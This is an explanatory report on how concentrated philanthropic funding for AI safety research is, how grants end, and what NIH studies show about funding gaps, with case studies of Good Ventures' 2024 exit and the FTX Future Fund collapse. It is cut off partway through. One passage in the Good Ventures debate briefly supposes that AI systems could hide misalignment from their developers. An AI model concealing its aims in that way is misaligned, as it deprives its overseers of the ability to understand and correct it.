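# Funder concentration and the defunding of AI safety research

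## Who pays for AI safety research, and how concentrated the money is

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through human misuse or by pursuing aims their developers never intended. Researchers examine the inner workings of models, test models for dangerous abilities, develop safer training methods and work on theory. AI companies do part of this work with their own staff. Nonprofits and universities do much of the rest, and they depend on grants for it. A small number of philanthropic funders supply most of the grant money.

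This dependence on a few funders is called funder concentration, and it matters most when a funder stops paying. A research line is a set of related questions and methods that one or more groups pursue. When it loses its funding, the people working on it have to find other money or give it up. An exit is any decision by a funder to stop supporting a research line, whatever the reason, and some exits are justified.

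### Who pays, and who decides

Philanthropic funders, governments and AI companies pay for AI safety research. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest from the grant platform Manifund, gives examples of each. In the United States the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which offers university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has over £27 million, and its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several philanthropies. The chipmaker NVIDIA has promised British researchers computing power that it values at $250 million over five years.

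In philanthropy, the people who provide the money often don't choose the grants. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, is a funder. Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is a grantmaker whose staff look for projects, judge them and recommend grants. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, Coefficient typically makes these recommendations to other bodies, which then pay the grants. They include the Good Ventures Foundation and two large charities that hold donors' money. Coefficient directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, of which over $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

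Funding can end because the owner of the money closes a whole area, as Good Ventures did with several in 2024, or because the grantmaker declines to recommend a renewal that the owner would have funded.

Other funds divide the roles differently. Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors, though it also runs its own funds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises the giving of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and relies on part-time recommenders. Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second funder in 2026. In regranting, the owner gives money to other people or organisations, who decide where it goes. In August 2023, for example, four people put $143,000 into a new research group called Timaeus, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever*. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, an alignment research organisation that has since received $160 million from Coefficient.

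### One grant, from first interest to renewal or refusal

Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* divides the life of a typical grant into five stages.

1. A member of staff, the investigator, identifies a possible grantee, holds a first conversation and writes a short note for senior colleagues. Some applicants come in through open calls instead and can skip this stage.
2. If the colleagues agree, the investigator studies the proposal in depth. This usually takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time.
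3. The investigator writes a fuller case, and senior staff decide whether to give conditional approval, often within two weeks.
4. The body that will pay carries out legal checks and gives formal approval. In 2024 the median wait for payment was 22 days for an American nonprofit and 76 days for a university abroad.
5. The investigator checks on progress, commonly every six months. As the grant nears its end date, a new investigation begins if the grant is eligible for renewal.

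Over 99.5% of the grants that pass the third stage go on to receive money, so the investigator and the approvers effectively decide what gets funded. That group has shrunk. By September 2026, a typical grant needed active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. A $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute was approved 12 days after the first conversation.

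An exit usually occurs at the fifth stage. Coefficient Giving's *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience* describes how grants from its farm animal welfare team can end, though its AI teams may work differently. A non-renewable grant, such as one for a single project, simply ends. For a renewable grant, the team aims to start the renewal investigation at least three months before the closing date. If it decides not to renew, it often pays for one more year at the same annual level, which it calls an exit grant, but this is at its sole discretion.

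Outsiders can't easily see when Coefficient refuses to renew a grant. By default, Coefficient publishes basic information about each grant on its website, but a refused renewal appears only as a gap where the next grant would have been. A single grantee's funding can depend on several renewal decisions. Epoch AI's *Funders* shows that Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the progress of AI, received general support from Coefficient of $2.0 million in June 2022, $6.9 million in April 2023, $4.1 million in April 2024, $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026.

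Funders also withdraw at other points. In October 2026, SFF withdrew a recommendation days after announcing it, because it objected to public statements by the recipient. A grantmaker can also close a route to funding without finding fault with any project. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026), who leads one of Coefficient's AI teams, writes that Coefficient had to close a call for proposals to free staff to create new organisations.

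### The sums for 2025 and 2026

The table below shows Manifund's figures as of 1 November 2026. Percentages are shares of the listed total. Several rows are grantmakers or pooled funds that direct others' money.

| Funder or grantmaker | 2025, $ million | Share | Expected 2026, $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72.2% | 1,000 | 54.0% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13.5% |
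| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 10.6% | 200 | 10.8% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5.3% | 100 | 5.4% |
| Astralis Foundation | not listed | – | 100 | 5.4% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6.2% | 64 | 3.5% |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0% | 45 | 2.4% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 2.6% | 40 | 2.2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 1.8% | 20 | 1.1% |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 0% | 11 | 0.6% |
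| GTR AI Safety Fund | not listed | – | 10 | 0.5% |
| Manifund | 6 | 1.1% | 8 | 0.4% |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 0.2% | 4 | 0.2% |
| Total | 566 | | 1,852 | |

Coefficient's share falls even though its giving more than doubles, because funding from everyone else grows from $157 million to $852 million. The largest new funder is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit whose wealth is mostly a stake in OpenAI. Most of the other big funders are long-standing ones. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* observed that AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from people newly concerned about AI safety.

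### The effective number of funders

Eight rows in the 2025 column hold money, but eight is a poor description of a field in which one grantmaker directs almost three quarters of the total. Economists who study market concentration have a measure that takes size into account. Write each funder's share of the total as a fraction, square the fractions, add up the squares and divide one by the result:

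N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

N is the number of equal-sized funders that would be as concentrated as the actual ones. If four funders each provide a quarter of the money, N is 1 / (4 × 0.25²) = 4, and if one funder provides all of it, N is 1. Squaring the shares gives large funders much more weight than small ones.

For 2025, the squared funding shares are 0.522 for Coefficient (0.722 squared), 0.011 for Longview, 0.004 for SFF, 0.003 for Macroscopic and 0.001 for the other four funders together. They add up to 0.541, and one divided by 0.541 gives an effective number of funders of about 1.8. For 2026, the squared shares are 0.292 for Coefficient, 0.018 for the OpenAI Foundation, 0.012 for Longview, 0.006 for Macroscopic and Astralis together and 0.002 for the remaining eight. They add up to 0.330, which gives an effective number of 3.0.

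The field therefore moves from the equivalent of fewer than two equal funders to about three. The second figure is much less certain because it rests on expectations. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is Manifund's estimate. The foundation said in June that it was finalising over $130 million in AI resilience grants, but by November it had not published a list of them. Without the foundation's row, the 2026 figure drops to 2.4. Longview's $200 million comes from hiring material that Longview has since taken down. The bulletin's July figure for Longview was about $350 million, calculated by doubling half a year's growth in a total on Longview's website. Using that figure instead of $200 million raises the effective number of funders to 3.3.

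Coefficient's row depends on what is counted. For 2025, Manifund added up the public grant lists of two Coefficient funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks. Coefficient itself reports $351 million for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding that year, which would make the 2025 figure 2.0. The public lists also omitted the $160 million for Resolution and a grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory. Coefficient reports commitments rather than annual spending. Redwood's grant covers two years and a $68 million renewal for Epoch AI covers three, so part of the money counted for 2026 will pay for work in 2027 and later.

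Some money is also listed under the wrong funder or counted twice. Of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its 2026 main round, $29 million is Moskovitz's, and the organisers of Lightcone Commons, a new fund with a similar process, listed him as the source of about $5 million of its first round. Counting both sums with Good Ventures raises the couple's share to about 56% and lowers the effective number to 2.9. Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants, $25.6 million over three years, some of which may be counted again in BlueDot's row. SFF's figure is also a little high because only about 86% of its 2025 money went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

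None of these corrections brings the 2026 figure to four. Including government programmes and company spending, nearly all of which the table omits, would change it more. But a company's budget for its own safety staff does little to help a university group that has lost its grant. The narrower count is therefore more useful for judging who could replace a departing philanthropic funder, with open government calls such as AI Forge as the main addition.

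### Concentration within a research line

Suppose two funders give $50 million each, so the field's effective number of funders is 2. If both spread their money evenly over every research line, each line also has an effective number of 2. If one instead pays for all the work on interpretability (reading what happens inside a model) and the other for all the work on evaluations (testing what a model can do), the field's number is still 2, but each line's is 1, and a single funder's exit can leave an entire line with no money. A line can also be less concentrated than the field, for example when the field's dominant funder ignores it and several small funders support it equally.

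Measuring the risk to a line of research requires repeating the calculation with each funder's share of that line's money. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, makes a similar argument about grantees. His test of over-concentration is whether another funder could become a grantee's majority supporter if the main one left, and he thinks that often no such funder exists. Lewars runs a fund and an advisory firm for donors, and he acknowledges the conflict of interest. Still, his test is a better guide to what happens after a funder leaves than a count of grantmakers.

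Epoch AI is an example of how far the two levels can diverge. Coefficient gave about 96% of the donations with published amounts on Epoch's list, $47.8 million out of $50.1 million, for an effective number of 1.1. The list omits most donations below $70,000, and Epoch also earns money from contracts with companies and governments, so Coefficient's share of its whole budget is lower. Diversifying is hard even for groups that want to. Muehlhauser says one reason grantees that Coefficient rates highly can still be short of funds is that they are looking for other donors, whose money is scarcer than Coefficient's.

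There is little data on how much funding each research line receives, as opposed to each organisation. Manifund runs Trace, a database of more than 4,900 AI safety grants, but AI assigned most of its subject tags, and Manifund warns that they may be inaccurate. Trace uses a guessed total for funders that do not report their grants. For example, itemised grants make up only 9% of the estimated giving of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. General support grants are also hard to assign to a research line, because the recipient may split them among several without outsiders knowing the proportions.

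### The money expected from Anthropic

Much more money may be coming. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on the stock market in November 2026 at $83 a share and a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, worth $112 billion at that price. If they gave away 1% of this in one year, that would be more than Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

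Very little of the pledged money has reached anyone yet. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports that Anthropic's registration document describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent with no legal force. The founders have not decided when they will give, how much or to whom, and they may have to hold their shares for up to a year. Two other pools of money, like the founders' pledges, depend on the share price for their value. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion a few days after the listing, into a Public Benefit Fund, but has announced no payment schedule. Employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion in stock, which the company will match with more.

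Anthropic employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and may sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. The Associated Press reports, in a story carried by KSL, that many of them cannot sell or give away most of their stock until spring 2027. Even then, the money may sit in donor-advised funds, which give the donor an immediate tax deduction but do not have to pay out a minimum amount each year.

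It is not known how much of the money will go to AI safety, and charities working on global health and animal welfare are preparing for the same donors. It is also unclear whether new donors will mean new decision-makers. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* named Coefficient, Longview and Astralis as well placed to receive or steer the employees' giving. Coefficient is Transformer's main funder. Manifund says Astralis accepts no money from employees of major AI companies. If most of the new donors follow the advice of Coefficient and Longview, the number of people who own the money will grow much faster than the number who decide where it goes.

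## How the loss of one funder ends a research line

A research line usually continues for a while after a funder leaves, because the group doing the work tends to have some reserves and other income to spend while it looks for new money. If the search drags on, the group stops hiring and people start to leave. They take unwritten knowledge with them and are no longer there to train newcomers. The group may do very little research in the months before its money runs out.

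Most of the evidence on these stages comes from American biomedical science, where one government agency, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), dominates funding much as Coefficient does in AI safety.

### Notice and runway

A group often can't tell whether it is about to lose its funder. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser writes that some grantees Coefficient rates well are waiting for a renewal decision because Coefficient lacks the staff to investigate them soon. A grantee can wait months without knowing whether it will be renewed or rejected.

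Employees may need to know sooner. Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) interviewed six heads of NIH-funded laboratories for *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*. One said that a union contract required giving staff six months' warning if their funding was not yet secure. Under a rule like that, a Coefficient grantee might have to warn its staff before the renewal investigation began.

Once the funder has gone, the group's runway depends on its reserves and on how much of its income it has lost:

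runway in months = 12 × reserves / (annual cost × share of income lost)

Suppose a research line costs $3 million a year, has $1.5 million in reserves and gets 75% of its income from one funder. If that funder leaves, the line loses $187,500 a month, and its reserves cover the gap for eight months. If the funder had supplied 25%, the gap would be $62,500 a month and the reserves would last 24 months. If the group must give warning six months before its reserves run out, it would have two months to secure new money in the first case and 18 months in the second.

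The group can make its reserves last longer by cutting costs. If it reduces its spending by a third, to $2 million a year, the loss of the 75% funder leaves a gap of $1.25 million a year, and the reserves last about 14 months. After the loss of a 25% funder, the remaining $2.25 million a year would cover the smaller budget indefinitely. But if salaries make up most of the budget, the group would have to cut roughly a third of its staff.

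### Finding a replacement

To pass Lewars's test, the $3 million line would need another funder that could pay more than half of its budget, or over $1.5 million a year. Most of the grantmakers on Manifund's list have the budget for it. But SFF recommended about $550,000 per grant on average in its 2026 main round, so it would have to give this line nearly three times that.

The larger a group is, the fewer funders can afford to rescue it. Redwood Research's latest grant from Coefficient is worth more than $35 million a year. To replace half of that, a new funder would have to give at least $17.5 million a year, more than a quarter of what Manifund expects SFF to give to all its grantees in 2026.

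A funder with enough money may also have no interest in the subject or the region. Macroscopic concentrates its AI safety giving on misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems. Astralis focuses on Asia and Europe. A group in California working on the mathematics of alignment might not fit either funder's priorities.

The test is too strict in one respect, because a group can survive without a majority funder. Three new funders paying $750,000 a year each would replace the $2.25 million that the example line has lost. Each would supply 25% of the group's income, so if one of them left, the group would have 24 months of runway instead of eight, assuming it still had its reserves.

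The replacement also has to arrive in time. The table compares an eight-month runway with the time that three grantmakers need. The figure for Coefficient Giving is the sum of the investigation time, the approval time and the median wait for payment in its own account of its process. The times for the other two come from Manifund.

| Route | Time needed | Left of an eight-month runway |
|---|---|---|
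| Coefficient Giving, typical grant | 2–6 months until payment | 2–6 months |
| Coefficient Giving, complex or multi-year grant | 5–9 months until payment | 3 months at most |
| SFF main round, 2026 | 5 months from deadline to recommendations | 3 months at most |
| Lightcone Commons, first round | 2 months from deadline to recommendations, as planned | 6 months at most |

Coefficient can move much faster for a project it strongly favours, but Coefficient may be the funder that has just left. The table also assumes that the group can apply on the day it loses its money. SFF closed its 2026 main round on 22 April and published its recommendations on 30 September. If the next round follows the same calendar, a group that loses its funder in May will wait about 17 months for an answer, which it can do if it has 24 months of runway.

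Many funders have no open application process. As of 1 November 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis had no open calls. Together they account for $650 million of the $852 million that Manifund expects from funders other than Coefficient this year. A group that loses its funder can send Macroscopic a proposal, but Macroscopic doesn't respond to most proposals.

Faster funding tends to come in smaller amounts. *Find funding fast* (2026) recommends BlueDot's Rapid Grants and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund for their speed. SFF also has about 40 "Speculators", who can approve grants outside its main rounds from personal budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. One Speculator's whole budget would cover the example line for less than three months of the gap.

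### What a gap in funding does to a laboratory

When no new money arrives, the easiest way to save is to delay hiring. After the US government began cutting science funding in 2025, the Boston Globe surveyed 367 Massachusetts researchers with NIH grants. Chemistry World's *US researchers are advising students not to enter academia* reports that most had delayed hiring, a third had laid people off and more than one in six had lost researchers to institutions abroad. These figures are consistent with labs freezing hiring before they lose staff, though a single survey can't establish the order.

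Studies of late renewals give better measurements. The NIH's standard grant for an independent laboratory, the R01, runs for four or five years, after which the laboratory must apply for renewal. Sometimes the NIH renews the grant but the new money arrives late. *Science, interrupted* (Tham, 2023) used spending records from 31 universities to compare laboratories that waited more than 30 days with laboratories that had little or no gap. It tracked both groups' spending from one year before the old grant expired to one year after and compared the changes, so lasting differences between the groups cancel out.

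Among laboratories with one R01, those with a funding gap spent 33% less in the average month and 96% less in the worst month. They took about nine months after the expiry date to catch up. Part of the difference may arise because laboratories in the comparison group that heard early about their renewal could start spending the new money in advance. Laboratories with several R01s kept their total spending stable because they had other grants.

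Tham also looked for an effect on publications, but the estimates were too imprecise to show whether there was one.

Tham, Staudt and colleagues tracked laboratory staff by linking spending records from 33 universities to tax and census data. Their sample had about 4,200 people in 600 laboratories with one R01 grant, and 13,500 people in 1,200 laboratories with several. About a fifth of the renewals came more than 30 days late, and the median gap among those was 88 days.

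In laboratories with one R01, a funding gap raised the chance that a person would stop working in the United States by 3 percentage points, an increase of 40%. Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers were the most affected. About half of those who stopped because of a gap appear to have left the country. Those who kept working in the United States earned 20% less than people from laboratories without a gap. The researchers found no such effects in laboratories with several grants.

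Gaps of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones, possibly because people decide to leave while they are still waiting for news, so much of the damage comes early. The laboratory heads described losing staff as the most disruptive result of a gap. One said of running a laboratory that "if you get behind it quickly circles down".

The NIH does not choose at random which laboratories have to wait. It may give priority to projects it thinks are better, which could explain part of the difference in later careers. Both studies also cover only grants that the NIH eventually renewed. The losses are probably larger when a funder leaves for good.

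### What leaves with the people

When a group's staff leave, its papers and published code remain, but much of what the staff knew is lost, such as which experiments failed and why, which results they never fully trusted, and which ideas nobody had time to try. This loss is hard to measure, and most of the evidence for it comes from individual cases.

Michigan Public's *Researchers say the Trump administration is finding new ways to punish science* (2026) describes one such case. Sean Eddy, a computational biologist at Harvard, led a team that wrote software for comparing DNA and protein sequences. The NIH ended his funding in 2025, and his laboratory shrank from more than a dozen people to almost none. Scientists around the world still use the software. Eddy estimates that the loss set his work back by a decade and, at 60, doubts that he can recover. He would like a younger biologist to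 take over the laboratory, but Harvard has frozen hiring.

Newcomers also lose their supervisors. Rebecca Fielding-Miller, who led a survey of 941 researchers with terminated NIH grants, says in CIDRAP News' *NIH grant terminations had outsized effect on minority researchers, data suggest* (2026) that science may lose both these researchers' work and the work their trainees would have gone on to do.

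*Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) reports a survey of 916 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in biomedicine, conducted shortly after the policy changes of early 2025. Barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from six months earlier. The share who said they were likely to stay in the United States fell by 21 points. These figures measure intentions, and some respondents who did not expect to stay will have stayed.

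The NIH terminated 2,291 grants and withdrew $2.45 billion between February and August 2025, according to *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups* (Oliveira, Huang and colleagues, 2026). They conclude that the cuts fell disproportionately on early-career researchers. Assistant professors, postdoctoral fellows and doctoral students held 630 of the terminated grants. But the claim of disproportion is weak, because full professors held 1,044 and the study did not compare the terminated grants with the NIH's whole portfolio.

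Junior researchers probably suffer more from a given cut because they usually have only one grant. *Critical Shortfall in NIH Support for Medical Physics Research* (2026) argues that established medical physicists can use their other grants to cover a temporary loss, while most new ones depend on their first R01 to set up a laboratory.

### The end of an organisation and the end of a line

Eddy's laboratory has nearly ceased to exist, but researchers in many countries still use its software. Development of the software is more at risk, because it requires people who understand the methods well enough to extend them and teach them to others.

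A research line can end without any organisation closing. *Their NIH Grants Are Back. But Nothing Is Back to Normal* (Lee, 2025) reports that after the terminations, Katie Edwards, who studies violence prevention at the University of Michigan, heard other researchers talk of a "pivot" to subjects that the government would still fund. An AI safety group could likewise keep its name and staff but move its theorists to paid model testing, which would end its theoretical work.

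A research line can also survive the closure of an organisation working on it. If a group of eight shuts down and three of its researchers take the same questions to another institute, the line has shrunk but survived. If all eight move to well-paid jobs on other subjects, the line has ended, even though nobody's career has suffered. A line ends when no group has both the money to work on it and someone who can train new people in it. Finding out whether a funder's exit ended a line therefore requires tracking what the researchers work on next.

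### The cost of starting again

In June 2025 a federal judge ordered the NIH to restore about 900 of the terminated grants. The order gave researchers a chance to restart abandoned work, and Lee interviewed more than a dozen of them. Some had trouble getting the money. Tara McKay of Vanderbilt University received a notice that her restored grant was worth $0, because its budget year had ended a few days earlier.

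Others had changed their projects in ways that were hard to reverse. Edwards had been running a randomised trial, in which one group receives a treatment and a control group does not. When the grant ended, her team gave the control group the treatment too, because it seemed the trial could not continue. Edwards believed the study could still go ahead as planned, but admitted that the change was methodologically unsound.

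Trust was slow to return as well. Organisations working with Wyatte Hall of the University of Rochester on a study of deaf children asked how they could know the same thing would not happen again. Juan Vazquez, a biologist who studies cancer resistance in bats, had planned to collect more than 200 animals, but he considered analysing only those he already had, fewer than 100, because the money might disappear again. Rachel Brewster, a biologist in Maryland, planned to spend her grant quickly on equipment and outside laboratories. A restored grant can therefore pay for less valuable research than it would have without the interruption.

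The news site Stat surveyed nearly 1,000 NIH grantees about a year after the cuts to NIH funding began. Healthcare Brew's *A year into funding cuts, where do NIH researchers stand?* (2026) reports that 35% had got all their funding back, 26% had got some of it and 27% had got none. More than a quarter had laid off lab members, according to Partnership to End Addiction (2026).

How hard a project is to restart depends on how far it had got. One Harvard researcher said her team could resume because it had already collected all its data and had only analysis and writing left, according to Harvard Chan School's *After some federal funds restored, researchers struggle to restart projects*. For projects stopped midway, the pandemic offers a comparison. *Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Cancer Researchers in 2020* quotes a Colorado researcher who called the shutdown of laboratories "a quick freeze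 and a slow thaw". In 2020, researchers at a British institute predicted a delay of six months to their own work and almost a year and a half to major advances for patients.

### How far this applies to small AI safety groups

The laboratories with one R01 resemble many AI safety groups. These laboratories had about eight people on average and spent most of their grant money on salaries. The laboratory heads also said that the R01 had few or no good substitutes, and AI safety groups that depend on Coefficient often have few or no good substitutes for its funding.

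A small nonprofit has less protection than a university laboratory. A university can move graduate students into teaching posts, and it sometimes lends a laboratory money until a grant arrives, although Tham, Staudt and colleagues heard that these loans are usually too small to save jobs. An independent group has only its reserves and whatever its other funders will add. But a group that spends heavily on computing can cut that spending first and keep its staff longer.

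The job market for AI safety researchers is also different. The NIH cuts hit thousands of laboratories at once, so many scientists were looking for work while other laboratories were also short of money. AI safety funding is growing quickly, and AI companies hire people with the same skills, so researchers who lose a grant are less likely to end up unemployed or leave the field. But good alternatives may also lead them to drop their line of research sooner.

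Restarting AI safety research should be cheaper in some ways than restarting biomedical research. Most of it involves no patients, animals or tissue samples, and a group can store its code and data at little cost. The main expense is hiring and training people again. Methods also go out of date as AI models change, so a team that returns after two years may have to repeat much of its earlier work on newer models.

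The general finding that groups with a single source of money lose people quickly when it stops, even briefly, probably applies to AI safety groups too. No comparable study has followed the staff of these groups, so the percentages can't be applied to them.

### When stopping is right

Some research lines should end. The researchers may have answered their question, or tried a method long enough to be fairly sure it doesn't work. AI companies may have taken over the work and be doing it well. A useful line can also lose out to a better one. Coefficient Giving expects to keep turning down good proposals to prioritize its most important bets. If a funder with a limited budget spends $3 million a year on a weak line, it can't spend that money on a stronger one. The weak line also takes up researchers' time, which may be scarcer than the money.

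Money already spent is a poor reason to continue funding a project. Oliveira and colleagues calculate that about 52% of the money for the terminated NIH grants had been spent by the time of cancellation, and they consider it probably wasted. But that money had already produced more than 14,000 publications, and continuing the grants would not have recovered it. The remaining cost matters more, because stopping a project that needs only a few more months to deliver most of its results saves little money and loses those results.

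A funder that is unsure also has to consider which mistake would be easier to correct. If it pays for one year too many, it loses a year's money and can stop at the next renewal. If it stops by mistake, it may later have to pay to rebuild the team, and some of the people won't come back. The NIH sometimes delays renewals in case better projects turn up later in the year, and Tham similarly argues that the disruption could outweigh the benefit of funding those projects, especially if the NIH's judgements of quality are unreliable.

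Suppose, using invented numbers, that another year of the example line costs $3 million, which is wasted if the line is not worth continuing, and that rebuilding the team after a mistaken stop would cost $6 million. If the chance that the line is worth continuing is p, stopping has an expected loss of $6p million and continuing has an expected loss of $3(1 − p) million. The two are equal when p is one third. A funder that puts the chance at 20% should therefore stop, but one that puts it at 40% should pay for another year, even though it thinks the line is probably a poor investment.

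The result depends heavily on the cost of rebuilding. If rebuilding cost only $1.5 million, perhaps because the code was well documented and the former staff were easy to rehire, the funder should stop unless p was above two thirds. The calculation also leaves out the research lost during the break, which favors continuing, and better uses of the researchers' time, which favor stopping.

The argument also works only if the extra year helps the funder decide, for example because an important experiment will finish or an outside expert will review the work. Without new information, the same calculation would justify another year at every renewal.

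## Four AI safety research lines that lost their support

Between November 2022 and November 2025, four organisations stopped paying for some or all of the AI safety work they had supported. A foundation wanted to be responsible for fewer subjects, a cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt, a government agency changed its plan, and a research institute lost confidence in one of its teams.

### Good Ventures leaves several areas

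In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes". It planned to keep increasing its giving in most of its existing areas, but by default it would not enter new ones in the near term. These sub-causes made up less than 5% of its yearly giving and less than 10% of its giving in any one focus area.

Good Ventures said that it had made the decision itself, without the staff of Open Philanthropy (as Coefficient Giving was then called), and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. Its reason was that each new area took up its leaders' time, and it had entered too many areas too quickly. It admitted that it was very likely passing up good opportunities and hoped that other donors would fund some of them.

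The percentages show that the decision changed little for the funder, but they don't measure its effect on the recipients. Five percent of $500 million in grants is $25 million, enough to cover the yearly cost of eight research lines at $3 million each. A foundation that supplies nearly all the money for a small subject can stop funding it with little effect on its own budget.

Good Ventures told the affected grantees before it told the public, but the news still surprised them, and Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, apologised for that. The announcement didn't give a timetable or list the areas, so grantees and onlookers pieced together their own list: research on digital minds, work on wild animals and on invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and several groups connected with the rationality community. Berger invited donors interested in digital minds to get in touch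 but did not name the other areas, so donors who might have replaced Good Ventures there had no easy way to find out which areas had lost funding.

Research on digital minds covers whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally, and how people should treat them if they do. The rationality community is a loose network of people interested in clear reasoning, many of whom worry about AI. They meet mainly on the web forum LessWrong. Oliver Habryka heads Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum.

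In a long public exchange with Habryka and others, Dustin Moskovitz wrote that almost every area he funds takes some of his energy, and that energy, attention and political influence run out sooner than money does. Areas he has doubts about demand the most from him. He gave insect welfare as an example. After thinking about it for a long time, he was still not convinced that it deserved money that could help chickens, cows or pigs, and he would rather see someone who believed in it take over. When choosing what to cut, he looked for areas where he had little conviction and expected the most trouble.

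He also felt responsible for what grantees did with his money, and he no longer wanted to discover that he had paid to give someone he loathed a platform. He first tried to handle this grant by grant, but his impression of a grant when it was made was a poor guide to how he would feel about the results. He did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to leave the matter to its staff, and he doubted that endowing independent regrantors would relieve him of the responsibility, so he cut whole categories of grants.

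Moskovitz worried that the subject of digital minds encourages people to believe that AI becomes dangerous by becoming conscious, as in the Terminator films, when it could cause a catastrophe in many other ways. He did not think the subject was unimportant, but he expected the research to need little money, and he wanted a different funder who would also explain it to the public. He objected when others summed up his reasons as fear of bad publicity.

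Habryka's main complaint was that Good Ventures had blacklisted certain methods, associations and conclusions, not just chosen fewer priorities. AI safety was still a priority, and Lightcone worked on it, yet Open Philanthropy's staff apparently could not fund Lightcone however useful they thought its work was. Moskovitz answered that he could not know every grantee and needed broad rules. By the end, they more or less agreed about what the policy was but still disagreed about whether it was wise.

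Habryka argued that researchers had begun studying digital minds because of their views on how AI would develop, and that their findings could affect practical decisions about safety. Another participant gave the example that developers might one day offer AI systems something in return for revealing that they are misaligned (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). To make such an offer, developers would need to know what the systems want, if anything. A third participant doubted that this could work, because an AI system would have good reason to suspect a trick.

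Habryka also blamed Open Philanthropy for the lack of other funders. He said it had declined to fund his work on SFF and on Lightspeed Grants, a programme meant to help more donors give, and that its staff had discouraged him from doing that work. Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear it and accepted a good deal of responsibility for the lost time. Habryka was speaking as a grantee who had lost funding, and another participant pointed out that Jaan Tallinn was already available to fund both projects. But Moskovitz did not dispute that the field depended on him too heavily.

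Habryka and Moskovitz disagreed about how the exit would affect other donors, though neither had much evidence. Habryka thought that unusual ideas had attracted Tallinn and the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin to the field, and that dropping those ideas would cost it money. Moskovitz found this hard to believe and thought that a less eccentric movement could have won many more supporters.

The funding gap for digital minds research lasted about 15 months. A few months after the announcement, one observer estimated that the research organisation Rethink Priorities had lost significant funding for this work, but called the estimate speculative. Rethink Priorities had raised some replacement money but had no long-term commitments. Its work on insects did better because another foundation, the Navigation Fund, agreed to support it through 2026.

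On 1 October 2025, Berger announced that Good Ventures was again open to recommendations on digital minds. It would also consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and some research on the long-term future, case by case. Berger played down the change, since Open Philanthropy was by then working with more donors and could already place some of these grants elsewhere. The reopening did not restore any particular grant, and Open Philanthropy had yet to decide which team would handle digital minds or whether to invite applications. Macroscopic also funds work on AI welfare, so by late 2026 researchers on digital minds had at least two large potential funders.

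Lightcone replaced Good Ventures' funding mainly with money from Tallinn. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), Tallinn was to give it $1,311,000. Of this, $811,000 was certain, and the other $500,000 was a matching pledge that paid 25 cents for each dollar from other donors. To collect the full match, Lightcone had to raise $2 million elsewhere by the end of March 2026.

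Moskovitz has since begun funding SFF alongside Tallinn, so his money could again reach some of the same circles. This does not show that he has changed his mind about any of the groups he dropped.

### The FTX Future Fund collapses

Moskovitz wrote that when FTX appeared, he felt the field was finally gaining a second large funder. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, and its Future Fund opened in February 2022 with AI among its main interests. The fund planned to give at least $100 million in its first year and said it might give up to $1 billion. By the end of June it had approved 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, some through regrantors. By September its commitments had reached about $160 million.

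In early November, FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and the exchange could not pay them. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Grantees had only a few days' warning, from news reports. The $160 million includes promised grants as well as payments, so grantees received less than that.

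Grantees that had already received their money risked having to return it. When a company goes bankrupt in the United States, the people managing its remaining assets can try to recover payments it made before it failed, which is called a clawback. Federal law generally lets them go back two years. The Future Fund had existed for less than nine months, so every grant it had paid fell within that period. A supplier can often keep its payment by showing that it provided goods or services of equal value, but a charity that received a gift usually can't.
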